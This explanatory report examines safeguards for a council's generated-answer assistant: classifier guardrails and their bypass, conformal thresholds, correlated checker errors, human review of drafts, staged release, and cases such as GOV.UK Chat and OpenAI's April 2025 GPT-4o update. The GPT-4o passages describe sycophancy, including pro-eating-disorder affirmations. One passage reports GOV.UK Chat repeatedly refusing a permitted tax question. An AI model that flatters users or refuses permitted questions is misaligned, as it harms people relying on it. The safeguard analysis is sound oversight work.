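The 2026 design probably explains little of the fall in Anthropic's refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The saving in computation is much clearer. A probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the software combines the two scores. At the council, the larger classifier would check about 550 answers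 a day instead of 10,000.

A council that rents its model can't add a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activations. It could instead run a small, cheap classifier first and send whatever that flags to a second one. An earlier version of Anthropic's system worked that way and added 28% as much cost as the older design did. The first classifier has to flag generously, because the second never checks what the first lets through.

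The low refusal rates also depend on the subject. Few people ask a chat service about nerve agents, and answers about them look very different from most other answers. Anthropic's results therefore support using a classifier to keep the council's assistant off forbidden subjects, but they provide little evidence of how well a classifier would detect an answer that gives a wrong deadline.

Determined users have got past checks of this kind, including every version that Cunningham and colleagues tested. However, the one serious weakness in the latest version took 30 hours to find.

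The monitor flagged every conversation in which a user hinted at or mentioned self-harm, but it missed about a quarter of those in which the chatbot responded badly. This matters to the council, which needs to detect both its claimants' distress and its assistant's faults. The intervals are wide, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and Szoke and colleagues say their results do not show that the monitor is ready for real use. After they broadened its instructions halfway through to cover harm to children, detection of rude or inappropriate remarks fell from 79% to 55%. The drop may be due to chance, since the two halves used different conversations, but operators should retest a check after changing its instructions, as they would the assistant.

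Most mental health chatbots have no comparable figures. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that developers had largely either not tested the accuracy of their crisis detection before release or not reported it. One of the 21 chatbots, HopeBot, replied to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Bista and colleagues aimed to flag 1% of good e-mails with each threshold. When they chose Claude's threshold from a set of labelled examples in the usual way, it flagged 4% of new good e-mails. The "higher" rows in the table above come from conformal calibration, a way of choosing the threshold that puts a proven limit on one kind of error.

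Suppose the council wants to block at most 1% of good answers. Officials first confirm that 999 answers are good, and the check scores each one for how suspicious it looks. When the assistant writes a new answer, the software computes

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of the 999 that score at least as high}}{1{,}000}$$

and blocks the answer if $p\le 0.01$. In other words, it blocks an answer that ranks among the ten most suspicious of the thousand. If the new answer is good and comes from the same kind of traffic as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any place in that ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Ties can only lower that chance.

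The proof holds however the check works, even if the check is useless. A check that gave random scores would block 1% of good answers, as guaranteed, but also only 1% of harmful ones. Bista and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee the detection rate or equal treatment of different groups. A check that blocks 1% of good answers overall could block 0.5% of them for most claimants and 10.5% for the one in twenty who write in broken English.

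The council could instead limit the share of harmful answers it misses. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes this approach for filters that block unsafe actions. With 99 known harmful answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their scores. But if one answer in 1,000 is harmful, officials would have to read about 99,000 answers to find those 99, which would take 3,300 hours at two minutes each. They could invent harmful answers, but then the 5% limit would be guaranteed only for invented ones.

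Both guarantees also hold only on average across the sets of examples the council might have collected. With any single set of 999 good answers, the true rate of false refusals could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

The guarantee depends on the new answers resembling the old ones. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $\varepsilon$, the limit rises from 1% to $1\%+\varepsilon$. Suppose student tenants begin to receive 5% of the good answers in September, and none of the 999 examples resemble theirs. The limit becomes 6%, and the council could block almost 600 good answers a day instead of 100. In the worst case, the check blocks every answer to a student but few good answers to anyone else.

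A new model behind the assistant can also change the answers, even if claimants ask the same questions, and a new version of the check changes the scores. In either case the council has to collect and score fresh examples. It should draw them at random, because answers that officials have already confirmed as good may come mostly from easy cases. Monitoring can warn the council that its traffic has changed, but as Bista and colleagues point out, it does not restore the guarantee. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which uses similar methods to decide when a model should stop reasoning, notes that such shifts tend to break all guarantees of this kind.

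### When two checks miss the same answer

An operator whose check misses 5% of harmful answers might add a second check. Stanley and Lettie compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which block a hazard unless the holes line up. If the second check also misses 5%, independently of the first, only 0.25% of harmful answers get past both, and the council would let one through every 40 days.

If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, and each misses a share $m$, the share that both miss is

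$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. At that correlation, two checks would both miss 2.9% of harmful answers, so the council would let through about two a week, compared with 3.5 with one check.

The three models judged which of two answers was better, so the correlation may differ for guardrails. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the reference answers, which would make all the judges look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues also found that ten judges based on smaller models provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

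Models probably share errors because they learn from similar data in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake. If the council's assistant and its output check have both learned the same outdated deadline, the check may approve an answer that gives it.

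Using a different kind of check may help more than using a different supplier, but the evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier had less in common than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of automatic judge made many of the same errors, and that using one after the other brought only small gains. The council's safest second check is probably the ordinary code that compares numbers with the cited page. It misses many errors, but it can't be misled by an old deadline learned in training.

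### Checking an answer before it is finished

Many assistants stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most guardrails in use read a complete message or answer. If the council streams its answers, such a check will finish after the claimant has read the text, but if it holds each answer back for the check, the claimant will see nothing until the check is done.

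Checking an answer while it is being generated causes new errors, because a fragment can mean something different from the whole. "You do not need to tell us about a lodger" is wrong for most claimants but may be right if the next words are "who moved out before your claim began". Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If a check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each good fragment, running it after every sentence will stop almost 10% of good ten-sentence answers.

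*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing checks on complete answers and on answers read sentence by sentence. On the paper's own test set, the classifier WildGuard-7B scored 95.4 out of 100 for complete answers, on a measure that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms. When it read the same kind of answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. GPT-5.5 flagged only 7% of the safe answers, but it caught just 31% of the harmful ones within two sentences.

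Yu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the software holds back each sentence until the check approves it, while the model writes the next one. For the check, they trained a classifier on unfinished answers. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. At that rate, the council's system would block about 740 safe answers a day. The actual number would probably be lower, because one of the test sets was designed to provoke false alarms with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

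If the software shows text before checking it, even an early detection can come after the user has read the harmful part. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) caught more than 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of their tokens. In a 100-token answer, that 30% is about 22 words, which is enough to give a claimant the wrong deadline. The software also has to stop sending text once a check flags the answer. During tests of Anthropic's prototype, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which is longer than a typical answer from the council.

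A 100-token answer usually takes only a few seconds to write, so the council can check the complete answer before showing any of it. This includes the last sentence, which often contains the exceptions.

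## Does human review restore control?

An official could also read a complete answer while the software holds it back. Once a person has approved an answer, it counts as a reviewed answer, even if a model wrote it. But this approval may be less reliable than approval of a scripted answer. An official can take as long as necessary over each of the council's 400 scripted answers, whereas the model generates 10,000 answers a day.

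### Before or after the claimant reads it

Whether review can prevent an error or only repair it depends on when someone reads the answer:

- If officials approve every draft before the software sends it, no error they notice reaches a claimant. But claimants have to wait, perhaps until the next morning.
- If officials approve only the drafts that an automatic check has flagged, most claimants get an answer at once. Errors that the check missed go out unread.
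- If officials read answers after the software has sent them, they prevent nothing for the first claimant. They can send that person a correction and fix the cause before others see the same error.

A correction can undo some errors completely. A claimant who reads "three months" on Monday and gets a correction on Tuesday has lost nothing. But someone with an eating disorder who gets Tessa's advice on cutting calories may follow it the same day. The council also can't send corrections to claimants who use the assistant without leaving contact details.

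### How many errors reviewers miss

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where some health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages and clinicians decide what to send. In a 2025 simulation of this work, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies and planted errors in four of the drafts. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

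An average of two thirds is about 13 physicians per draft, so the result does not depend on one unusually subtle error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians also noticed missing information about as often as false statements.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records of real patients from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, where a model advised the clinicians rather than the patients. A panel of physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 of the encounters, and 67 of the harmful recommendations, more than half, appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The tool also led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first notes in 118 encounters.

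An older study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), shows how drafts can influence the people who edit them. Six cancer specialists answered questions from invented patients, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The specialists thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was.

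Those rates are dated because GPT-4 is long out of date, but the effect on the editors may still hold. The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to what the specialists had written unaided. Agreement between specialists, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen, Guevara and colleagues suspect that the specialists had adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own. If the council's officials agreed with each other more after it introduced drafts, that would not show that they were right more often.

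Reviewers catch many obvious errors. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system, of which clinicians had used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69. Clinicians had mostly avoided drafts with the wrong patient's name or data. Some subtle faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were more common in the drafts they used, but the largest of these differences was 1.1 percentage points, or only one or two of the 132 drafts. A model labelled the errors, and in a separate check on 100 messages its labels matched a physician's exactly only half the time.

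Review works much better in at least one related task. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were frequent in those notes, and a clinician who has just dictated a note knows what it should say, whereas an official who reads a draft about an unusual tenancy may not know the right answer without looking it up.

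### Why they miss them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident text worsens the bias, but found no studies that had tested this directly.

There is better evidence that people follow a system they have come to trust. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The experiment compared right suggestions with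 wrong ones, so it does not show how much the ten correct ones at the start affected the results.

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, yet physicians missed most of them. Officials at the council would see much longer runs of good drafts. If one draft in 1,000 is harmful and an official spends 30 seconds on each, the official will read for more than eight hours, on average, between one harmful draft and the next.

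Reviewers also let through problems they have noticed. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine Indian eye surgeons answered questions about cataract surgery. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

The study's timings suggest another reason. The surgeons took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 27.9 seconds to deal with a draft. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50.2 seconds each, so the other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each. Reading a draft of around 60 words takes roughly 15 seconds, which left the surgeons about six seconds to consider what might be missing. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged, so an official with a long queue has a strong reason to judge the next draft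 acceptable.

In hospitals, reviewing AI drafts often saves no time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI-written replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply.

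Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues' results are also the best argument in favour of drafts. Other surgeons, who didn't know how their colleagues had produced the answers, judged 14 of those written from scratch harmful, compared with seven of those that began as drafts. They did not rate the original drafts separately, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from their colleagues' review of the drafts.

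### Can an operator make review work better?

Cognitive forcing is a technique for making reviewers stop and consider what they might have overlooked. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which the technique failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The paper argues that a human reviewer, like a second automatic check, improves safety only if the reviewer fails on different cases from the model.

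Changing how reviewers edit has had a small effect. In a third condition of the cataract study, surgeons had to tell the model what to change rather than edit the text themselves. They changed more drafts (35.4% instead of 23.6%), and raters found the results slightly less harmful. But each changed answer took 85.3 seconds, much longer than writing one from scratch, and the model sometimes introduced new errors.

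The Stanford team tested a tool that could warn clinicians about errors in a draft before they send it. The tool gives a model up to five similar messages, with the replies clinicians sent, and the model checks the draft for errors. With these examples, it found 58% of the individual errors that a physician had identified in the 100 test messages, compared with 29% without them. Even with the examples, more than half of its warnings were wrong, and the team did not test whether clinicians corrected more errors when they saw the warnings.

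Automatic reviewers, at least, need a different approach to missing information. Fox and colleagues removed single facts from clinical notes and asked models to score the incomplete and complete versions. The models did little better than chance at scoring the incomplete version lower, though they were much better at noticing added or altered facts. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts established in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The best version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. For each common topic, the council could give its officials a similar list of facts to check, such as the deadline, the exceptions and how to report a change. Fox and colleagues tested the method on models, so it might not help people as much.

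Highlighting the passage behind each claim should at least save officials from searching for it. But they might also feel reassured by a highlighted passage that supports only half the sentence. Few studies have tested whether highlighting improves the review of drafted replies.

The same is true of planting errors in the queue to keep reviewers alert, but the council can also use planted errors, without a trial, to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. If officials catch 35 of 100 planted errors, the council can estimate that their true catch rate is between 26% and 45%. If they also correct three real errors a day, five or six more are probably getting through, assuming the planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. The software has to withdraw any planted error that an official approves. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that guidance on clinical AI consistently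 calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it is working.

### The staff behind Therabot

In the trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, trained staff reviewed every reply after it was sent and contacted the participant if it was inappropriate, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant's suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct a reply, such as one that gave medical advice.

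The trial gave 106 people access to Therabot. About 95% used it, and they sent an average of 260 messages each. If each message got one reply, staff supervised about 26,000 replies and corrected one in 2,000. At the same rate, the council's officials would have five answers a day to correct. The true rate of bad replies could be higher, because staff could correct only what they noticed. As many as one user in eight may have received a reply that needed correction.

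The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with its staff. Twenty-eight interventions probably explain little of the average improvement in symptoms, but they could matter a lot to the trial's safety record. An operator that offered such a chatbot without staff could not rely on that record. When the app detected a risk, it showed a button for calling emergency services, but the people running the trial did not consider that enough. Heinz told Dartmouth that the team had to be ready to intervene, "possibly right away". Participants used the app more at bad times, such as the middle of the night, so an operator would need staff then too.

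Such supervision is hard to extend to everyone who needs help. At 30 seconds per reply, reading the 260 replies sent to one user takes two hours and ten minutes. Jacobson counts 1,600 patients for every available provider. Reading the replies to all of them would take nearly 3,500 hours, or about 11 people working full time for eight weeks. These reviewers would not all have to be therapists, but they would need training and pay. In July 2026 Therabot was still in beta testing, with several trials in clinical settings finishing or about to begin, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The researchers still warned that such systems could become dangerous to people in crisis without a clinician's oversight.

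### Eighty-three hours a day

At 30 seconds each, about what the eye surgeons needed, the council's 10,000 answers would take 83 hours and 20 minutes to read. That is a full day's work for 11 officials, every day of the week. Writing every answer themselves, at 52 seconds each, would take officials 144 hours. Drafts would therefore save about 40% of the work, but the service would still be closer to a call centre than to an automated service.

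An official needs 13 hours and 20 minutes to read the 400 scripted answers, and has to read them only once. Even if the council spent an hour on each one, including a lawyer's opinion, the 400 hours would be less than it spends approving drafts in five days.

The council can reduce how much officials read by sending them only flagged drafts. Suppose again that 10 of the 10,000 daily answers are harmful, and that an automatic check flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the good ones. Suppose also that officials catch a third of the harmful drafts they read, as the physicians did in the simulation, and approve all the good ones.

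| Arrangement | Reading per day | Harmful answers claimants receive | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check or review | None | 10 | 0 |
| Officials approve every draft | 83 hours 20 minutes | 6.7 | 0 |
| Officials approve flagged drafts | 55 minutes | 6.8 | 0 |
| Software blocks every flagged draft | None | 0.5 | 100 |
| Officials read every answer afterwards | 83 hours 20 minutes | 10, of which officials can correct 3.3 | 0 |

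On these assumptions, having officials review only the flagged drafts protects claimants almost as well as having them review every draft, with about a ninetieth of the reading. Blocking every flagged draft protects claimants far better, because officials who miss two thirds of harmful drafts will release most of the harmful ones that the check flagged. However, officials who review flagged drafts also release about 100 good answers a day that would otherwise be blocked.

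Officials would probably read a draft more carefully if they knew a check had flagged it. If they caught 90% of the harmful flagged drafts, only about 1.5 a day would reach claimants. The 95% figure may also be optimistic for wrong deadlines and missing exceptions. The council could measure both rates with planted errors before deciding whether officials may release a flagged draft or the claimant should get a reviewed fallback answer.

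The council could also reuse the drafts that officials approve. If many claimants ask when to report a lodger, an official can check one good answer thoroughly and add it to the scripted answers, so that nobody has to read a new draft each time the question comes up. Officials would still have to read each draft answer to a rare question, and those are the questions the council wanted generated answers for.

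## How are generated answers watched and corrected after release?

Some wrong answers will reach claimants even if officials approve every draft, and more will if they don't. The council therefore has to find errors while people are using the assistant, and limit how many people each error reaches. Operators usually do this in a cycle:

1. The operator opens the assistant to a small group.
2. Software logs the conversations. Staff read a sample of them, plus any that an automatic check has flagged or a user has complained about.
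3. Somebody finds a fault.
4. The operator blocks the affected topic, returns to an earlier version (a rollback) or withdraws the assistant.
5. The team repairs the cause and repeats its tests.
6. The operator decides whether to open the assistant to a larger group.

### How long a fault lasts

The delay between the first harm and the correction is the time the operator takes to notice the fault plus the time it then takes to stop giving users the faulty answer. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than a day after receiving screenshots of its diet advice, but Cass had upgraded the chatbot the year before.

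Suppose the council's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day. Forty of them go to student tenants asking for a deadline, and 20 of those are wrong. Officials spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day reading 100 randomly chosen answers, at two minutes each. They recognise a third of the wrong answers they read, as the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

Let $N$ be the number of answers per day, $f$ the share with the fault, $R$ the number officials read and $c$ the chance that they recognise the fault when they see it. The average time until they notice it is

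$$\frac{1}{Rfc}=\frac{1}{100\times 0.002\times\frac{1}{3}}=15\text{ days}$$

and the average number of students who have received the wrong deadline by then is

$$Nf\times\frac{1}{Rfc}=\frac{N}{Rc}=\frac{10{,}000}{100\times\frac{1}{3}}=300$$

The share $f$ cancels out. Officials take longer to notice a rarer fault, but it affects fewer people each day, so the total stays the same. The council can reduce the total by reading more answers, by recognising more of the errors or by giving fewer answers, as in a staged release. The table assumes that officials read 100 answers a day in either case and that the repair takes three days.

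| | Open to 5% of claimants | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadlines per day | 1 | 20 |
| Average time until an official notices | 15 days | 15 days |
| Students affected by then | 15 | 300 |
| Students affected during the repair | 3 | 60 |

The small release doesn't help officials find the fault any sooner, so the council has to keep the first stage going long enough for them to find it. If it opened the assistant to everyone after a week, there would be a 63% chance that officials hadn't yet noticed this fault. The search can take much longer than 15 days, and one time in twenty it takes more than 45.

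Officials could also choose which answers to read by topic. If they divided the questions into 20 topics, including student tenants, and read five answers on each, they would notice the fault after a little over a day, when about 24 students had received the wrong deadline. But if they had put student tenants under a general topic with 500 questions a day, they would again need 15 days. Reading by topic works best for faults in subjects the council already thought might cause trouble.

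Once an official has confirmed the fault, the council can shorten the second part of the delay by blocking questions from students until the repair is ready. The block also gives the fallback answer to twenty students a day who would have received the right deadline. A rollback affects all claimants and works only if the supplier still offers the earlier model. When the council brings back an old model or system prompt, it should keep its current documents, or the assistant may quote last year's rates.

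### GOV.UK Chat, one group at a time

The British government took almost three years to bring GOV.UK Chat from a prototype to a public launch.

| When | Who could use it | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Staff, then a few members of the public, then invited users | About 12, then 1,000 invited |
| From November 2024 | Users of a web pilot | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions |
| October 2025 | Testers of the GOV.UK app on iPhones | 641 people, 2,670 questions |
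| From 26 March 2026 | Any user of the app, without publicity | Over 7,800 people and 15,000 questions by mid-May |
| From 14 May 2026 | Any user of the app, with publicity | 563,000 registered users could opt in |

The first prototype, from July 2023, used a GPT-3.5 model. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of about two weeks, each ending with a decision about the next step. Only staff took part in the first three phases, and colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave. The team later analysed survey responses from 157 invited users, nearly 70% of whom found the answers useful. But experts judged the answers less accurate than GOV.UK requires, and a few answers contained invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

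Before the next stage, the team split pages into sections because some had been too long for the model to read. The web pilot came a year later and began with questions about business, according to ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024). Some people in the pilot got no answer because their questions were too ambiguous, so the team enabled the assistant to ask a clarifying question. By March 2026, it answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

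DSIT, the department responsible for the assistant, published an official record for the app pilot that describes the checks around the model. Ordinary code rejects any question that contains something like an email address or a card number. A language model then sorts the question into a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a genuine question about government, and picks one of several response strategies the team defined in advance. One layer of guardrails blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes an answer. A second layer calls a language model again to check the finished answer for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice.

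All this took an average of 10.7 seconds per answer. The Government Digital Service attributes the wait to its choice of accurate but slower models. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers, and they liked seeing an answer appear as the model wrote it. The team would have to redesign some of its guardrails to show answers this way.

Software also monitors the assistant's performance continuously and flags possible problems for people to review. Team members with permission can read questions and answers for 12 months, and the system records who has looked at them. In the web pilot, the team scored 1,084 answers, about 5% of the total. In the much smaller app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions, half of the total. The smaller pilot let staff review a larger share of the answers, as the council's 5% release had.

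Small stages can miss rare harms, however well staff read the answers. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 had a 6% chance of occurring during the app pilot and a 54% chance during the seven weeks before the public launch. If all 563,000 registered users opted in, it would affect about 56 of them. The early groups also differed from the later public. The web pilot started with business questions, and the app pilot started with people who had agreed to test software on their iPhones. Since March 2026, demand has been strongest for tax, transport and benefits.

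### What "90% accurate" means

The assistant's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, though the starting figure is slightly uncertain. In November 2024 a minister told Parliament that answers in the first user tests had been accurate 80% of the time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 76% and 80% figures may come from different samples or definitions of accuracy.

The team combines expert assessments with model judges, whose measures include factual precision and factual recall. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that are true, and recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. An answer that gives the right deadline but leaves out an exception has perfect precision but imperfect recall. Assessors counted such an answer as inaccurate.

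The Government Digital Service gives no breakdown of the remaining 10% into false and incomplete answers. If one answer in 100 is false and nine are incomplete, users face a much smaller risk than if the numbers are the other way round. (An omission can do as much damage as a false statement, of course, if it concerns the one exception that applies to the user.)

The 90% also has to be read with the 88%. If it covers only questions the assistant answered, then out of 100 questions within its scope, about 79 got an accurate answer, nine got an answer that fell short and 12 got none. The 12 are not necessarily failures, because no answer can be better than a wrong one. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put more than 22,000 questions of this kind to general-purpose models. The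 models tried to answer every one, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong. One small model wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

Few results have been published since launch. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) states that performance in the first weeks was at "the same level" as in the recent pilot, but gives no figures. At that level, up to 1,300 of the first 15,000 questions would have received inadequate answers.

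The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum cases for its own staff. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that samples taken in use had higher error rates than the pilot. The same investigation, by a campaign group critical of the tool, found that the department's experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries from April to July. At that rate, even experts who recognised every error would catch only about one in 333 faulty summaries.

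### What outside testers found

According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that GOV.UK Chat had undergone "independent evaluation", but she did not name the evaluator in her answer. Several outsiders tested the assistant after its public launch.

The tax lawyer Dan Neidle asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The assistant replied that the scheme "does not have an upper income limit", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The limit is £100,000, which the rise would have brought him to. When he asked about selling two MacBooks for £1,300, the assistant brought up capital gains tax, which does not apply to them.

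The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, asked the GOV.UK chatbot about a range of common tax problems in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises a complete and correct answer about bank interest. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would arise. The tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment, the chatbot began with a confident "No". That is right only if the person's total income stays below £35,000, and the chatbot suggested checking the threshold only later in its answer.

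A writer for the consumer group Which? asked the assistant how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and it repeatedly refused to answer. According to one of its messages, the answer did not meet the service's content guidelines, so the second layer of guardrails had probably blocked it. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* also describes an answer about rental income that was correct but did not mention that landlords have to choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

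LITRG's testers found accuracy below 90% but noted that their sample was much smaller and covered only tax. They and the other outsiders chose their own questions, as did the reporters who tested New York's chatbot, so these tests cannot establish an error rate. The tests do show that the remaining 10% includes plainly false statements as well as omissions.

It is also unclear how long such errors last. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) repeated LITRG's findings on 21 July, two months after the tests, but did not say whether the assistant still gave the same answers. The Government Digital Service does not make fixes for individual questions, so it can't correct only the answer about the sister's house. It could presumably send all questions about gifts of property to a preset strategy that only links to the right page, until a more general fix is ready.

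### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had far more users than GOV.UK Chat and far less time to react.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing. The company's standard tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

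Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically mention flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured it. The company chose to act on its users' approval rather than its testers' unease.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings, so it partly measured what training had already rewarded.

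VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how people outside OpenAI soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

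OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and recognised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly removed much of the problem, and began a rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. About five days passed between the first release and the end of the rollback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even this fairly quick correction probably came after a very large number of people had used the new version.

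The update reached everyone in about a day, but OpenAI took three days to recognise the fault, so releasing it gradually did not help.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the measurements looked good, and to give more weight to what expert testers noticed. It also promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known weaknesses. It acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems, such as changes in tone.

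### What monitoring misses

People can't report an error they don't know about. A student who reads "three months" on the council's website has no reason to complain. She may report her change of circumstances in the tenth week and learn only then, from an official, that she is late. If the council relied on complaints alone, 1,400 students would have received the wrong deadline by that time.

Even users who notice something wrong may not report it. In GOV.UK Chat, the option to give feedback is in a menu next to the text box. The Government Digital Service also surveyed users, but analysed only 576 responses from the web pilot's 10,136 users and 45 from the app pilot's 641. It can't rely on users to check the answers either. Under "human review" in its record, DSIT wrote only that users can see which pages an answer came from and should verify it there. But in the 2023 experiment, some people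 dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

Privacy rules prevent teams from reading other conversations. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions with detected personal data before storing them, so its team can't later find out what those people needed. If the council did the same, its log would lack many messages from claimants who paste in a whole letter, and these claimants may find the rules hardest to understand. Which? reports that the government stores conversations separately from users' login identities. This protects users but probably makes it harder to write to everyone who received a particular wrong answer.

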